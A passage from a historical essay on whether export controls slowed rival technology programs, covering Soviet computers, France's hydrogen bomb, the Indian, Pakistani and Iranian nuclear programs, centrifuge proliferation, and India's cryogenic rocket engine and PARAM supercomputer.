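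The Ryad engineers imitated how IBM's machines behaved without copying them part by part, which took them as long as IBM had taken to develop the originals. They showed prototypes of a small model in 1971, but the largest did not go into production until 1977. Users still gained a lot, including disk storage and printers with Cyrillic letters. The partners then set out to imitate IBM's next family, the System/370, which had appeared in 1970. Goodman expected the new models to enter production between 1979 and 1982, nine to twelve years after IBM's, compared with a lag of about eight years for the first round.

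### Buying and stealing chip technology

Soviet chipmakers depended even more directly on foreign technology. In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to acquire Western equipment and know-how, including the means to make integrated circuits. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of what CoCom's history implies for controls on China, reports that about a thousand KGB agents were stealing technology by the early 1980s. About 60 of them worked from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. A CIA official complained that the Soviets had illegally acquired hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment for designing and making chips. American and West German firms helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory.

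Estimates of the Soviet lag differ widely, partly because they measure different things. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export controls, put the American lead in electronics at two to five years and gave the controls part of the credit. Around then, Western experts cited by Time put Soviet computers three to ten years behind, depending on the kind of technology, and did not think the gap was closing. The Defense Department later calculated that the Soviet acquisition effort had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Wellman, however, still saw a widening gap in computers at the end of the 1980s. The two could both be right, since a country can learn to make a few good chips for its missiles while the computers in its offices fall further behind.

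The department took its figures from documents that a former engineer in Directorate T had leaked. The department had an interest in stricter enforcement, and Soviet officials had reason to exaggerate their spies' achievements. If the estimate is even roughly right, though, Soviet engineers could make good use of foreign equipment when they got it, and a tighter embargo would have held them back more.

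### Why the Soviet Union did not catch up

Central planning explains much of the failure. A computer factory's most important target was usually the number of processors it made, so its managers gave less attention to printers and disk drives. They also avoided beating the target by much, because planners might raise it the next year. Customers could not drop a bad supplier, because planners decided who supplied whom.

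Good foreign equipment often went to waste in this system. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, an article from the American diplomats' association, cites a 1975 survey in which 85 percent of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. Managers at one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction for opening a valve to specify using both hands and turning it three times counterclockwise.

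Soviet engineers, like Chinese makers of chip equipment today, were also trying to catch up with technology that kept advancing. The historian Chris Miller argues that copying guaranteed they would stay behind, because the West had moved on by the time they had reproduced and equipped a factory. But copying did not hold back Japanese companies. Goodman points out that they also built machines compatible with IBM's, and were the most successful at it. Unlike Soviet factories, they had to compete for customers and could buy Western parts and machinery freely, so the comparison can't show whether planning or the embargo did more damage.

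Levin and her colleagues put nearly all the blame on the Soviet system. They report that even studies designed to measure the effect of export controls found no substantial evidence that it was large. They also note that the gap persisted after the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and after it tightened them ten years later. This is a weak test, because even the relaxed rules kept back the most advanced computers. They conclude from the Soviet case that broad controls on China would do little, but that a short list of sensitive items, enforced jointly with allies, could still delay it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* also blames the Soviet economy for most of the lag. It is more pessimistic about export controls on China, because Chinese firms are much better at using the technology they obtain.

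Others give the embargo more weight. Philip Hanson concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls his study of Soviet technology imports authoritative. Cappiello argues that Western controls and the Soviet response to them together widened the gap far more than anyone had expected. The Soviet government caused some of the isolation itself by restricting its engineers' travel and preventing the technology it obtained from spreading within the country.

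Without the embargo, the Soviet Union would probably have used more and better foreign computers, but it would still have trailed as a manufacturer. Western Europe offers a rough comparison. Its companies could buy most American technology and operated in market economies, yet most still struggled against American competitors in their own countries. The embargo probably hurt most in chipmaking equipment and the fastest scientific machines. It held back ordinary office computers much less, because the Ryad partners could get IBM's programs and manuals anyway.

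Soviet computing became less independent over these decades, although critics of denial expect it to produce a more independent rival. By the late 1970s, besides Ryad, the Soviet Union was developing a large scientific computer that resembled an American Burroughs machine and minicomputers that resembled Hewlett-Packard's. Goodman ranked the Soviet industry's hardware output second only to that of American companies, but its engineers were waiting to see what the Americans would do next.

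### France's computers and its hydrogen bomb

The United States also refused computers to France, an ally, but only for the nuclear force France was building. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) set a policy of opposing new nuclear forces outside NATO's control. Inria's *Séminaire supercalculateurs* (2013), a set of slides on the history of French computing, records that France's Atomic Energy Commission was interested in the large machines that IBM and Control Data announced in 1964. The United States refused an export licence in May 1965.

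In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a program to build a French computer industry around a new company, CII. The American refusal was one reason for the plan, but the government also worried about losing the commercial market. In 1964 the American company General Electric had taken control of the computer business of Bull, France's leading manufacturer. The plan did little to replace the refused machines. According to Inria, it concentrated on medium-sized business computers, and the proposal for a large one remained very vague.

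CII never succeeded commercially. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the program's archives, finds that the government had wanted to create an ordinary industry but ended up as the program's financier, entrepreneur and customer. In 1975 the government gave up on an independent CII and arranged its merger with the American-controlled Honeywell-Bull.

The refusal gave CII almost none of the protection from competition that Napoleon's blockade had given French cotton spinners. It covered only weapons work, so French businesses could keep buying from IBM and its American competitors. In 1969 France had 148 large computers, more than any other country in Europe. Seven of them were from Control Data's 6000 series, which the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted.

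Despite the refusal, France tested a hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968, a little over three years later. It had tested an atomic bomb in February 1960, and the eight and a half years between the two tests were longer than any of the other four nuclear powers had needed. In *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, Billaud and Journé (2008) mostly blame the French government for the delay, though the computer embargo looks like an obvious explanation. Pierre Billaud, who directed the laboratory that designed the weapons, recalls that the Defense Ministry refused to pay for hydrogen bomb research and that de Gaulle made it urgent only after realizing that China might build a hydrogen bomb first. In January 1966, de Gaulle demanded a test by 1968.

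Billaud's laboratory already had an American supercomputer, an IBM Stretch. In June 1965, a month after the refusal, one of his department heads wanted to devote all the available computing power to a new simulation program. Billaud thought the scientists needed an idea rather than a better program, and he removed the department head. In April 1967 Michel Carayol, one of the laboratory's scientists, found the idea. His superiors paid it little attention until September, when they added his design to the next year's tests. A tip from a foreign source then sped up the work.

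Billaud lost his post in 1966, so he has reason to blame ministers. But he could easily have blamed the embargo for the delay, and he did not. Computing did matter, since a puzzling result in one simulation helped lead the team to Carayol's idea. A faster machine might have produced such a result sooner, but it probably would not have made up for years without a budget.

American officials came to doubt that the refusal achieved much. In 1975 France wanted a newer Control Data machine, the CDC 7600, for weapons design. Some officials hoped to approve the sale in return for a French signature on the treaty banning atmospheric tests, or for stricter French rules on nuclear exports. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt doubted that a single computer would buy either concession. In 1976 Kissinger recommended that Ford approve the sale. A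 refusal would not stop French nuclear development, he wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, "though it may slow that process somewhat". He thought the French might try combining several less advanced American computers they already owned, much as Indian engineers later built supercomputers by linking ordinary processors.

### One working bomb and an industry that has to keep up

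Under the same president, France's bomb program succeeded while its computer industry failed. The weapons scientists had to solve one problem and had no customers to win over. Once their design worked, American improvements did not make it useless. The hydrogen bombs France put on its submarines in 1976, eight years after the test, were still a formidable deterrent, whereas a business computer that reached the market eight years late would have found few buyers.

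The Soviet Union also remained a military equal of the United States while its computers fell behind. Its armed forces had priority for money, equipment and the best engineers, and warheads and missiles could work with fairly old electronics. Such electronics were less adequate for military tasks that required a lot of computing. Goodman says that the Soviet space program ran on a "computing shoestring", and gives this as one reason the Americans increasingly outshone it.

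## Nuclear programs under supplier controls after India's 1974 test

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. Until then nuclear exporters had no equivalent of CoCom, and each decided for itself what to sell. In 1975 seven of them, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common rules, and these meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Myron Kratzer, a senior American nuclear official at the time, disagreed with the usual view that India's test led to the group's creation. He told R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, that Brazil's program was the main impetus and that the Indian test mostly served to conclude talks already under way. Kemp reports this in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving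 Beyond Pretense* (2014).

### India finishes its reactors alone

India already had substantial nuclear facilities and expertise when its suppliers withdrew. The CIRUS reactor had been running since 1960, and a plant near Mumbai had been extracting plutonium since the mid-1960s. More than a thousand Indians had trained at American nuclear laboratories. India also had two American power reactors at Tarapur and a Canadian one in Rajasthan, with a second one half-built beside it.

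Canada suspended its nuclear help within days of the test and ended it for good in 1976. The United States kept shipping fuel to the Tarapur power plant for a few years, but a 1978 law barred nuclear exports to countries that would not open all their nuclear plants to inspectors. France took over the fuel supply in 1982.

Indian engineers finished the second Rajasthan reactor on their own, and it entered service in 1981. They then slowly built more reactors from the Canadian design. The first Rajasthan reactor, built with Canadian help, had taken eight years. The first near Madras took 13, from 1971 to 1984, and the first at Narora took 14, from 1976 to 1991. Heavy water was also scarce. An explosion shut a new heavy water plant at Baroda in 1977, and other plants ran years late. Western investigators later concluded that India had secretly bought heavy water through a West German broker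 to cover the shortage.

In the mid-1980s the Indian government planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but it had only 2,720 that year. Targets like this are usually too high, and India was also short of money, so suppliers' refusals explain only part of the gap. Their effect is easier to see in the fuel supply. In 2008–09 India's reactors ran at only about half of capacity because Indian mines could not supply enough uranium. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restrictions in 2008, imports began, and by 2012–13 the reactors were running at about 80 percent. New Indian mines also helped, but foreign uranium did much to end a shortage that had lasted for years.

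The refusals did less harm to India's weapons program. Indian scientists designed and built Dhruva, a research reactor more than twice as powerful as CIRUS. Dhruva started up in 1985 and, after technical trouble, reached full power in 1988. It gave India a larger supply of plutonium that no foreign supplier had any claim to.

India's next nuclear tests came in May 1998, 24 years after the first. The gap was mostly due to political decisions in New Delhi, so it does not measure how much time export controls gained. Indira Gandhi did not order a second test after 1974, and her successor, Morarji Desai, opposed nuclear weapons. Gandhi considered testing again in the early 1980s but decided against it. In 1995 American satellites spotted preparations for a test, and Washington pressed the Indian government into calling it off. By then India could probably drop a nuclear bomb from an aircraft.

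If Canada had stayed, India would almost certainly have had more nuclear electricity sooner, but Canada would have insisted on inspecting the new reactors. India instead built a group of power reactors alone, and nobody could inspect them. When it agreed to separate its civil and military plants, it kept eight of these reactors closed to inspectors.

### Pakistan and the stolen designs

Pakistan started with much less, essentially a small Canadian power reactor in Karachi and a modest group of trained scientists. Its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, decided in January 1972 to seek a bomb, a few weeks after Pakistan lost a war to India. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* says that India's test spurred the program. The test did speed it up, but Bhutto had made the decision two years earlier.

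Pakistan first sought plutonium by ordering a reprocessing plant from a French company in 1974. The United States offered Bhutto combat aircraft to give up the plant, threatened to cut off aid, and pressed France, which withdrew in 1978. Richard Cleary, who studied these negotiations for the Sokolski volume, concludes that stopping a sale can gain time but seldom changes the mind of a government set on making its own nuclear material.

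By 1978 Pakistan had another route. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company, had copied centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers. He returned home at the end of 1975 and soon took charge of an enrichment project. Since he began this work more than two years before France withdrew, the cancellation cannot have caused Pakistan to turn to centrifuges, but it probably made them more important. Pakistan had no large plutonium-producing reactor of its own until 1998.

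Khan's buyers ordered metal tubes in the Netherlands, gas-handling equipment in Switzerland and electrical equipment in Britain. Export rules then covered complete centrifuges better than parts, and governments often noticed an order only after the goods had left. China helped more directly. According to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009), it gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design between 1981 and 1986, and its technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was working. Pakistani officials have called their bomb indigenous, and Pakistan did run its own plants and train its own engineers, but it relied on a Dutch centrifuge design, European parts and a Chinese bomb design.

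Kemp estimates that Pakistan could make enough material for about one bomb every two years from around 1983. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990, and the country held its first tests in May 1998, two weeks after India's. It is unusually hard to estimate how quickly Pakistan would have built a bomb without supplier controls. The French plant would have been open to inspectors and would have needed used fuel from the Karachi reactor, which was also under inspection. Had France finished the plant, Pakistan could have had plutonium in the early 1980s, but only by openly breaking its agreements. American pressure also faded just when it might have had an effect. The United States cut off aid in 1979 but restored it two years later because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

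### Kemp's history of the centrifuge

Kemp argues that a developing country could have built centrifuges by itself, although Khan's purchases suggest otherwise. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies. He said in an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions* that the work covered 21 programs and included conversations with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, among them Pakistan and Iran.

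The basic centrifuge came out of the Soviet Union, where captured German and Austrian scientists helped perfect it by 1953. The United States was already trying to keep centrifuges from spreading. In 1954 it stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling some to Brazil, according to the National Security Archive (2015). But the captured scientists went home in 1956, and the US Atomic Energy Commission hired one of them, Gernot Zippe, to reproduce the Soviet machine. The commission doubted that the design had much potential and published his reports. In 1960 it changed its mind and persuaded every Western research program to make its work secret. Within ten years nine countries had working centrifuges, and most of the newer programs had started from Zippe's reports.

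Kemp found that these programs were small. The early American and British teams never had more than 15 technical staff. Though they had no relevant experience and only basic metalworking equipment, each team developed a machine fit for mass production in about 15 months. The British hired unskilled workers to make parts for their first pilot plant. Australia's program had between three and six people and took almost six years to get a group of linked machines working. The unaided programs with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to develop a machine ready for mass production.

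Kemp considers building a centrifuge plant easier than building a prototype, though it is a larger job. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan 2025) quotes his comparison with the wartime gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which employed 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, he writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year. He puts the cost in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

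Of the twenty countries, 17 began with simple machines that export controls do not effectively restrict, and Kemp counts 14 that succeeded without foreign help. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, says 13 in his review of the article, *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. Kemp concludes that technology stopped being a real barrier in the 1970s and 1980s and that nearly any country could now build basic centrifuges. He wants governments to address the fears and ambitions that make states want a bomb. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he still considers some controls useful against high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb.

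The evidence against relying on denial is limited. Most of the unaided successes happened in countries such as Sweden, Italy, Japan and France, which had plenty of good machinists and engineers even in the 1960s. A country with a prototype ready for mass production also has more work to do before it has a plant. India began its centrifuge work in 1972 and announced only in 1986 that it had enriched uranium, which fits the average of 25 months poorly. In the early 1960s, American experts thought a country such as Cuba or Egypt would need about eight years and outside help, according to the National Security Archive. That estimate is surely too pessimistic now, because machine tools and published information have improved greatly. But few poor countries in Kemp's sample tried to build centrifuges without help, so the sample is a weak test of the estimate.

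The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and turned to illicit purchases abroad. Kemp replies that Pakistan and Iran had programs before they received help and would almost certainly have succeeded alone. The purchases do not prove that the states had no alternative, but nobody can check Kemp's claim either, because Pakistan and Iran dropped their simpler projects once they had Khan's designs.

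Kemp also warns that closing down the smugglers could backfire. Western intelligence agencies were watching Khan's network, so states that bought from it were easier to discover. A state that cannot buy may build at home, which is harder to detect. The agencies missed the Soviet Union's centrifuge plants for 34 years. Kemp writes that centrifuge plants give off almost nothing a satellite could see, but Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, answers that heat probably gave away a secret North Korean plant at Kangson.

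### Why Iraq and Libya failed

Iraq and Libya had oil money and willing sellers, but neither produced a bomb. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium, with little success. It started a centrifuge project in 1987, which floundered until several German engineers arrived with drawings and practical advice. Kemp finds that foreign help clearly sped up centrifuge programs in only two countries, Iraq and South Africa. In both cases, experienced engineers came in person. Iraq still had only prototypes when the Gulf War ended the project in 1991.

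Export controls do not explain much of this. West German firms sold Iraq a great deal of equipment in the 1980s, and the suppliers tightened their rules only after inspectors discovered how much. Hymans blames bullying managers. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer also focuses on how Iraq and Libya were run. She argues that Iraq's leaders supervised their program badly for years but had brought it fairly close to success by 1991. Libya never came close, because Muammar Gaddafi had weakened the ministries and other institutions that a large technical project needs.

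Libya worked on centrifuges on and off from the 1980s. It began buying from Khan in 1997 and gave up the program in 2003 in return for an end to sanctions and its isolation. Kemp agrees that Libya failed because it could not sustain a stable development program, with or without Khan's help.

These failures weaken the claim that most states could build centrifuges if they wanted to. Kemp accepts that a state has to know how to run a research program, but treats the states that cannot as a small group. Such states may well make up a large share of the governments that want a bomb. Montgomery cites research showing that personal dictatorships pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments and succeed less often. Denial probably works best against these regimes, since they have to buy what they cannot organize themselves to make. Kemp made a similar point to MIT News, saying that technology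 barriers can make such internal weaknesses worse.

### South Korea and Taiwan give in

American pressure stopped the programs of South Korea and Taiwan, which were much better organized than Iraq or Libya. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began secret weapons work in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn a division of troops and told its Asian allies to do more for their own defence. He ordered a reprocessing plant from France, as Pakistan did. The United States threatened to withhold financing for a power reactor and let Park understand that the alliance was at risk. He cancelled the order in January 1976.

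Taiwan's program took longer to stop. Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor of the same type as CIRUS, and in 1976 and 1977 the United States made it dismantle a small reprocessing laboratory and stop related work. Some of the research continued or resumed. In January 1988 the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States, and within weeks the US government made Taiwan shut down the reactor.

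The United States denied both governments reprocessing but continued to protect them and sell them power reactors and fuel. It could therefore threaten to withdraw valuable support, which Khrushchev could no longer do to Mao after the summer of 1960. Kemp notes that such pressure has worked mainly on states that depend for their security on a government strongly opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons. It did not work on Pakistan or Iran.

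Miller's finding that sanctions deter dependent states from starting programs fits this pattern, though it concerns a later period. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that required the president to cut off aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing technology, so other governments could see in advance that a weapons program would put their aid at risk. The finding is plausible but hard to prove, because a government deterred by sanctions looks the same as one that never intended to build a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan avoid this problem because both had clearly started programs.

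### Whether foreign help brings a bomb closer

If suppliers can slow a program by refusing to help, the states that did get help should have acquired the bomb more often. Kroenig tested this with data on 156countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted help as "sensitive" if it involved designing a weapon, supplying a large amount of bomb material, or building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Twelve states received such help. He then used a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the chance that a state without the bomb gets it in a given year.

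Sensitive help raised that chance by 711 percent, or about eightfold. Among the 18 states that Kroenig's data classify as having weapons programs, it raised the chance by 338 percent. The second figure is more relevant to denial, because suppliers rarely need to refuse bomb technology to states that do not want a bomb. A country's own industry mattered even more. States that made their own steel and had more than a certain amount of electricity were about thirty times as likely to get the bomb as similar states that did not.

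The percentages are less precise than they sound. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help. Kroenig reports that his result remains statistically significant if he leaves out any one of the three, but not if he leaves out any two. Suppliers also choose whom to help, and may prefer governments that are already determined and capable. Kroenig tried to correct for this by comparing recipients with similar states that received no such help. He found an even larger effect, but he could match states only on traits he could measure. In *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler report that the effect disappears when they use broader measures of a state's capacity.

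Scholars also disagree about the effects of civil nuclear help. Kroenig found that states that received help with ordinary reactors were, if anything, less likely to get the bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* analyzes more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and finds that such help makes states more likely to start weapons programs and to get the bomb, especially if they face a security threat.

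Montgomery goes further than Kroenig's other critics and argues that some help slowed its recipients down. His main case is Khan's network. Khan had stolen plans for a complicated centrifuge that Urenco had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete, and Khan had no one to explain the designers' choices, but Pakistan dropped a simpler design of its own to follow them. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the centrifuge Pakistan eventually built took six years to develop, against an average of two for simple centrifuges developed at home. Khan then sold the design to Iran and Libya, where it caused the same problems. Because his customers all needed the same parts, intelligence agencies learned what to look for, and in 2003 they tracked a shipment bound for Libya from the factory to the ship.

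Kroenig and Montgomery can both be right, because they largely describe different kinds of help. French engineers built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant worked, whereas Khan mostly sold drawings and second-hand parts. Visiting engineers can teach skills that drawings leave out, as the Soviet specialists did in China. A supplier that wants to slow a program should therefore probably worry most about the help its own engineers give.

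Montgomery's case also has a weak point, because Pakistan's simpler machine might have taken much longer than two years, given the country's industry at the time. North Korea did better with Khan's help than the other recipients. It chose a better Pakistani model and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, although its first test, in 2006, used plutonium.

### Four ways of slowing Iran

Iran has faced export controls, sabotage, a negotiated agreement and bombing, so its program gives some idea of what each can do. In the 1970s the Shah was a favoured customer for Western reactors. After the 1979 revolution the Western companies left, and in the 1990s the United States talked China and others out of several sales. Iran began its centrifuge work around 1985, bought its first designs from Khan's network in 1987, and started enriching uranium at its Natanz plant in 2006.

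Twenty-one years is about ten times Kemp's average, but export controls account for only part of the difference. Iran was at war with Iraq until 1988, its program was badly run, and Khan's design was poor. Kemp calculates that the machine delivers less than half its intended output. The Iranians knew it was bad, but Montgomery notes that they could not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. Controls on special materials probably contributed to that delay. The controls could not stop Iran from making the older machines, and it had about 19,000 of them by 2014.

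Sabotage delayed Iran less. Around the end of 2009, a computer virus called Stuxnet, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them, and its total production of enriched uranium kept rising during 2010. In April 2021, an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Within days, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet and most of the way to weapons grade. It may have been planning this anyway, but the attack gave it a reason to go ahead.

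The agreement of July 2015 had a larger effect, which inspectors could measure. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium in exchange for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would then need a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. Jenkins had asked in 2014 whether the number of centrifuges was worth risking the talks over, since a limit on technology could only be a hurdle. The number did affect how much warning the world would get. But the agreement held only while both sides wanted it. President Trump withdrew in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. It had kept its engineers and continued to develop better centrifuges, and by 2024 American officials estimated that it would need only one or two weeks to make enough material for a bomb.

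In June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Israel began bombing its nuclear sites on 13 June and killed more than a dozen of its nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and cruise missiles from an American submarine hit a nuclear complex at Isfahan. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that Iran could rebuild in a few months if it tried, and the Pentagon soon afterwards estimated one to two years.

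Kemp argued in 2014 that a program a country has built for itself is harder to destroy, unless the attackers also kill most of the engineers who know how to rebuild it. He contrasted such programs with Syria's, which never recovered after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007, because North Korea had supplied the reactor and Syria could not make another. By 2025, Iran had been making its own centrifuges for nearly twenty years. The United Nations restored its sanctions that September, including a ban on selling Iran enrichment equipment, but Iran no longer needed to import most of that equipment. Iran had also restricted the inspectors after the attacks, and at the end of 2025 they still could not verify where the 440 kilograms were.

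## Rockets and supercomputers refused to India, Argentina, Iran and China, 1987 to 2016

In April 1987 the United States and six allies formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal agreement to restrict exports of rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, along with their engines, stages and know-how. Satellite launchers use much of the same technology as long-range missiles, so the rules affected civilian space agencies too.

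### India tries to buy a rocket engine

The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) ran into these rules when it tried to buy a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. These propellants give more push per kilogram than the alternatives, but the hydrogen has to stay below minus 253 degrees Celsius until it reaches an engine that runs at over 3,000 degrees. The United States first flew such an engine in 1963, and the Soviet Union only in 1987. ISRO wanted one for the top stage of a new rocket, the GSLV, which would carry the two-tonne communications satellites that India was paying foreign companies to launch.

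ISRO had studied cryogenic engines since 1971 without giving them priority. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, a French company offered its technology for 10 million rupees in the mid-1970s, and ISRO declined because its engineers were busy with another French engine. In 1983 a study team finished a 15-volume plan for an Indian engine, but the first money for a laboratory came three years later. ISRO then estimated that developing the engine would take 15 years at home, or six with imported technology. Japan refused to sell, talks with the United States failed, and France now wanted a thousand times its earlier price.

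In January 1991 Glavkosmos, the Soviet Union's commercial space agency, agreed to supply two finished stages and the technology to make more, for about $128 million. The MTCR limited an engine's total impulse (its thrust multiplied by its burning time), and the Soviet engine's total impulse was about fifty times the limit. According to The Week, ISRO official S. Chandrashekhar warned that American law would require sanctions and that the Soviet Union was in no condition to resist them. He later said that nobody at ISRO would listen.

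On 11 May 1992 the United States imposed sanctions barring ISRO and Glavkosmos from American exports, imports and government contracts for two years. In *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992), the State Department offered to consider a waiver if they dropped the deal. American negotiators also offered Russia, which had inherited the contract, $400 million of business related to the International Space Station and a share of the satellite launch market. Russia's space chief, Yuri Koptev, told a parliamentary hearing that American goodwill was worth considerably more than the Indian contract, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993). In July 1993 Russia told India that it could not transfer the technology. Under a revised contract, it sold ISRO seven finished stages instead.

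No country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine, because the propellants boil away too quickly for a weapon that has to stand ready. American officials worried more about what Indian engineers might learn from the Russians, such as how to join rocket stages. But India had already flown a two-stage missile, the Agni, in 1989. The refusal probably did little to slow Indian missiles, and it mostly hurt the satellite program.

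### Copying the engine without an explanation

ISRO started its own project in April 1994, with Soviet documents and experience with a small one-tonne engine. In Frontline's *Will be able to repeat the success* (2014), S. Ramakrishnan, who ran the centre that built the engine, says that Indian companies made an engine identical to the Russian one, using drawings based on papers that had arrived before the cut-off. He also says that there was no technology transfer. Both statements can be true, because the papers were in Russian, were ambiguous in places, and did not explain the designers' choices. After 1993 the Russians refused to answer questions about critical parts, including a booster pump and the valve that meters the liquid oxygen. Ramakrishnan thought they wanted to keep ISRO as a "tied customer" for finished stages.

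In July 1993 ISRO's chairman, U. R. Rao, told The Hindu that a GSLV with an Indian engine would be ready to fly in about four years, but his engineers were privately saying ten. Two Indian companies had to learn new manufacturing methods, such as joining the metal of the thrust chamber in a vacuum, and ISRO rejected some of their early parts. Test firings began in February 2000. The first engine blew up when a flame from leaking hydrogen cut a control line. By the end of 2003 three engines had run for a total of more than an hour and a half. On the engine's first flight, in April 2010, a hydrogen pump stopped within two seconds of starting. ISRO spent more than three years finding and correcting the possible causes. A GSLV with an Indian engine first put a satellite into orbit on 5 January 2014.

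Meanwhile the GSLV flew with the Russian stages, which were heavier and less efficient than ISRO had expected. On its first flight, in April 2001, it carried a 1.5-tonne satellite instead of the planned 2.5 tonnes. Frontline counts two successes in the six launches that used Russian stages. It attributes two of the failures to the Russian equipment and the other two to ISRO's own boosters.

### How much of the delay came from the refusal

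People often cite the case as successful indigenization because India can now build cryogenic engines without Russia. In 2017 a larger cryogenic engine of ISRO's own design worked on its first flight. But ISRO had planned to launch the GSLV in 1995 or 1996, so the first successful Indian engine was about 18 years late. The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* (2014) says that India should have had it two decades earlier and names the refusal as a major reason for the delay, but warns against blaming everything on foreign powers.

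The French engine that ISRO chose in the 1970s is a better baseline for estimating the delay than ISRO's own schedule, which was too optimistic. About 35 Indian engineers worked in France to learn the technology, yet ISRO took 11 years, from 1974 to 1985, to test its own version, and flew it only in 1993, when it had a rocket to put it in. At a similar pace, and with full Russian help, India would have had a working cryogenic engine in about 2002 and might have flown it a few years later. By this estimate, the refusal delayed India by about ten years, and ISRO would have missed its schedule by the remaining years even with Russian help.

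ISRO also made itself vulnerable by waiting for an import. It estimated that developing its own design would take 15 years, so if it had started in 1986, it would have had an engine in 2001. Instead it turned to the Soviet design, and then lost the help of the people who could explain it.

The refusal may have brought the project more money. FlightGlobal reported that India was speeding up work on the GSLV and its engine after the revised deal, and that almost half of the $330 million space budget for 1995–96 went to the rocket. However, the government had approved the GSLV in 1990 and would have spent much of this money without sanctions. ISRO also remained interested in imports. In December 2025, Russia agreed to transfer the technology for a large kerosene-burning engine, according to Business Today's *Game-changer for ISRO*.

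### PARAM and the Cray

India replaced the supercomputer it was refused much faster than it replaced the rocket engine. In the 1980s it wanted to buy a supercomputer from the American company Cray. The United States feared that Indian scientists would use it to design nuclear weapons, and after long negotiations allowed only a modest model for weather forecasting, which arrived in 1988. Siddhartha (1996), in *Regimes of Denial and our Required Responses to Them*, a presentation to Indian industry, says that American officials monitored the computer on site to make sure India kept its promise not to use it for nuclear work. Also in 1988, the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build a supercomputer within three years. C-DAC completed its first, the PARAM 8000, in 1991.

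PARAM divided each calculation among many cheap processors, whereas the Cray used one extremely fast one. Indian engineers had good reason to think this would work, because an aeronautics laboratory in Bangalore had already used the method for airflow calculations in 1986. C-DAC designed the machine and its software but bought the processors. The first PARAM used British chips made to be linked together, and later models used American ones. The United States was refusing India finished supercomputers, but companies freely sold ordinary processors, and C-DAC could not have built PARAM without them.

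By November 1994 C-DAC had exported PARAM machines to Canada, Germany and Russia. But PARAM replaced the Cray only for some kinds of work. Programmers had to rewrite their programs for it, and calculations that were hard to split into parallel parts gained little. Siddhartha wanted to show that denial had backfired on the United States, but he rated two other Indian parallel machines of the time as only equal to mid-range American engineering workstations.

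In October 1995 the Clinton administration relaxed its controls on computer sales to most of the world, including India, because ordinary processors had become so fast that the old limits covered common business machines. Siddhartha also suggests that India's own machines led the United States to relax its controls on sales to India, and they may have helped. PARAM gave India useful computing power a few years before it could easily have bought the same.

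### Argentina gives up a missile

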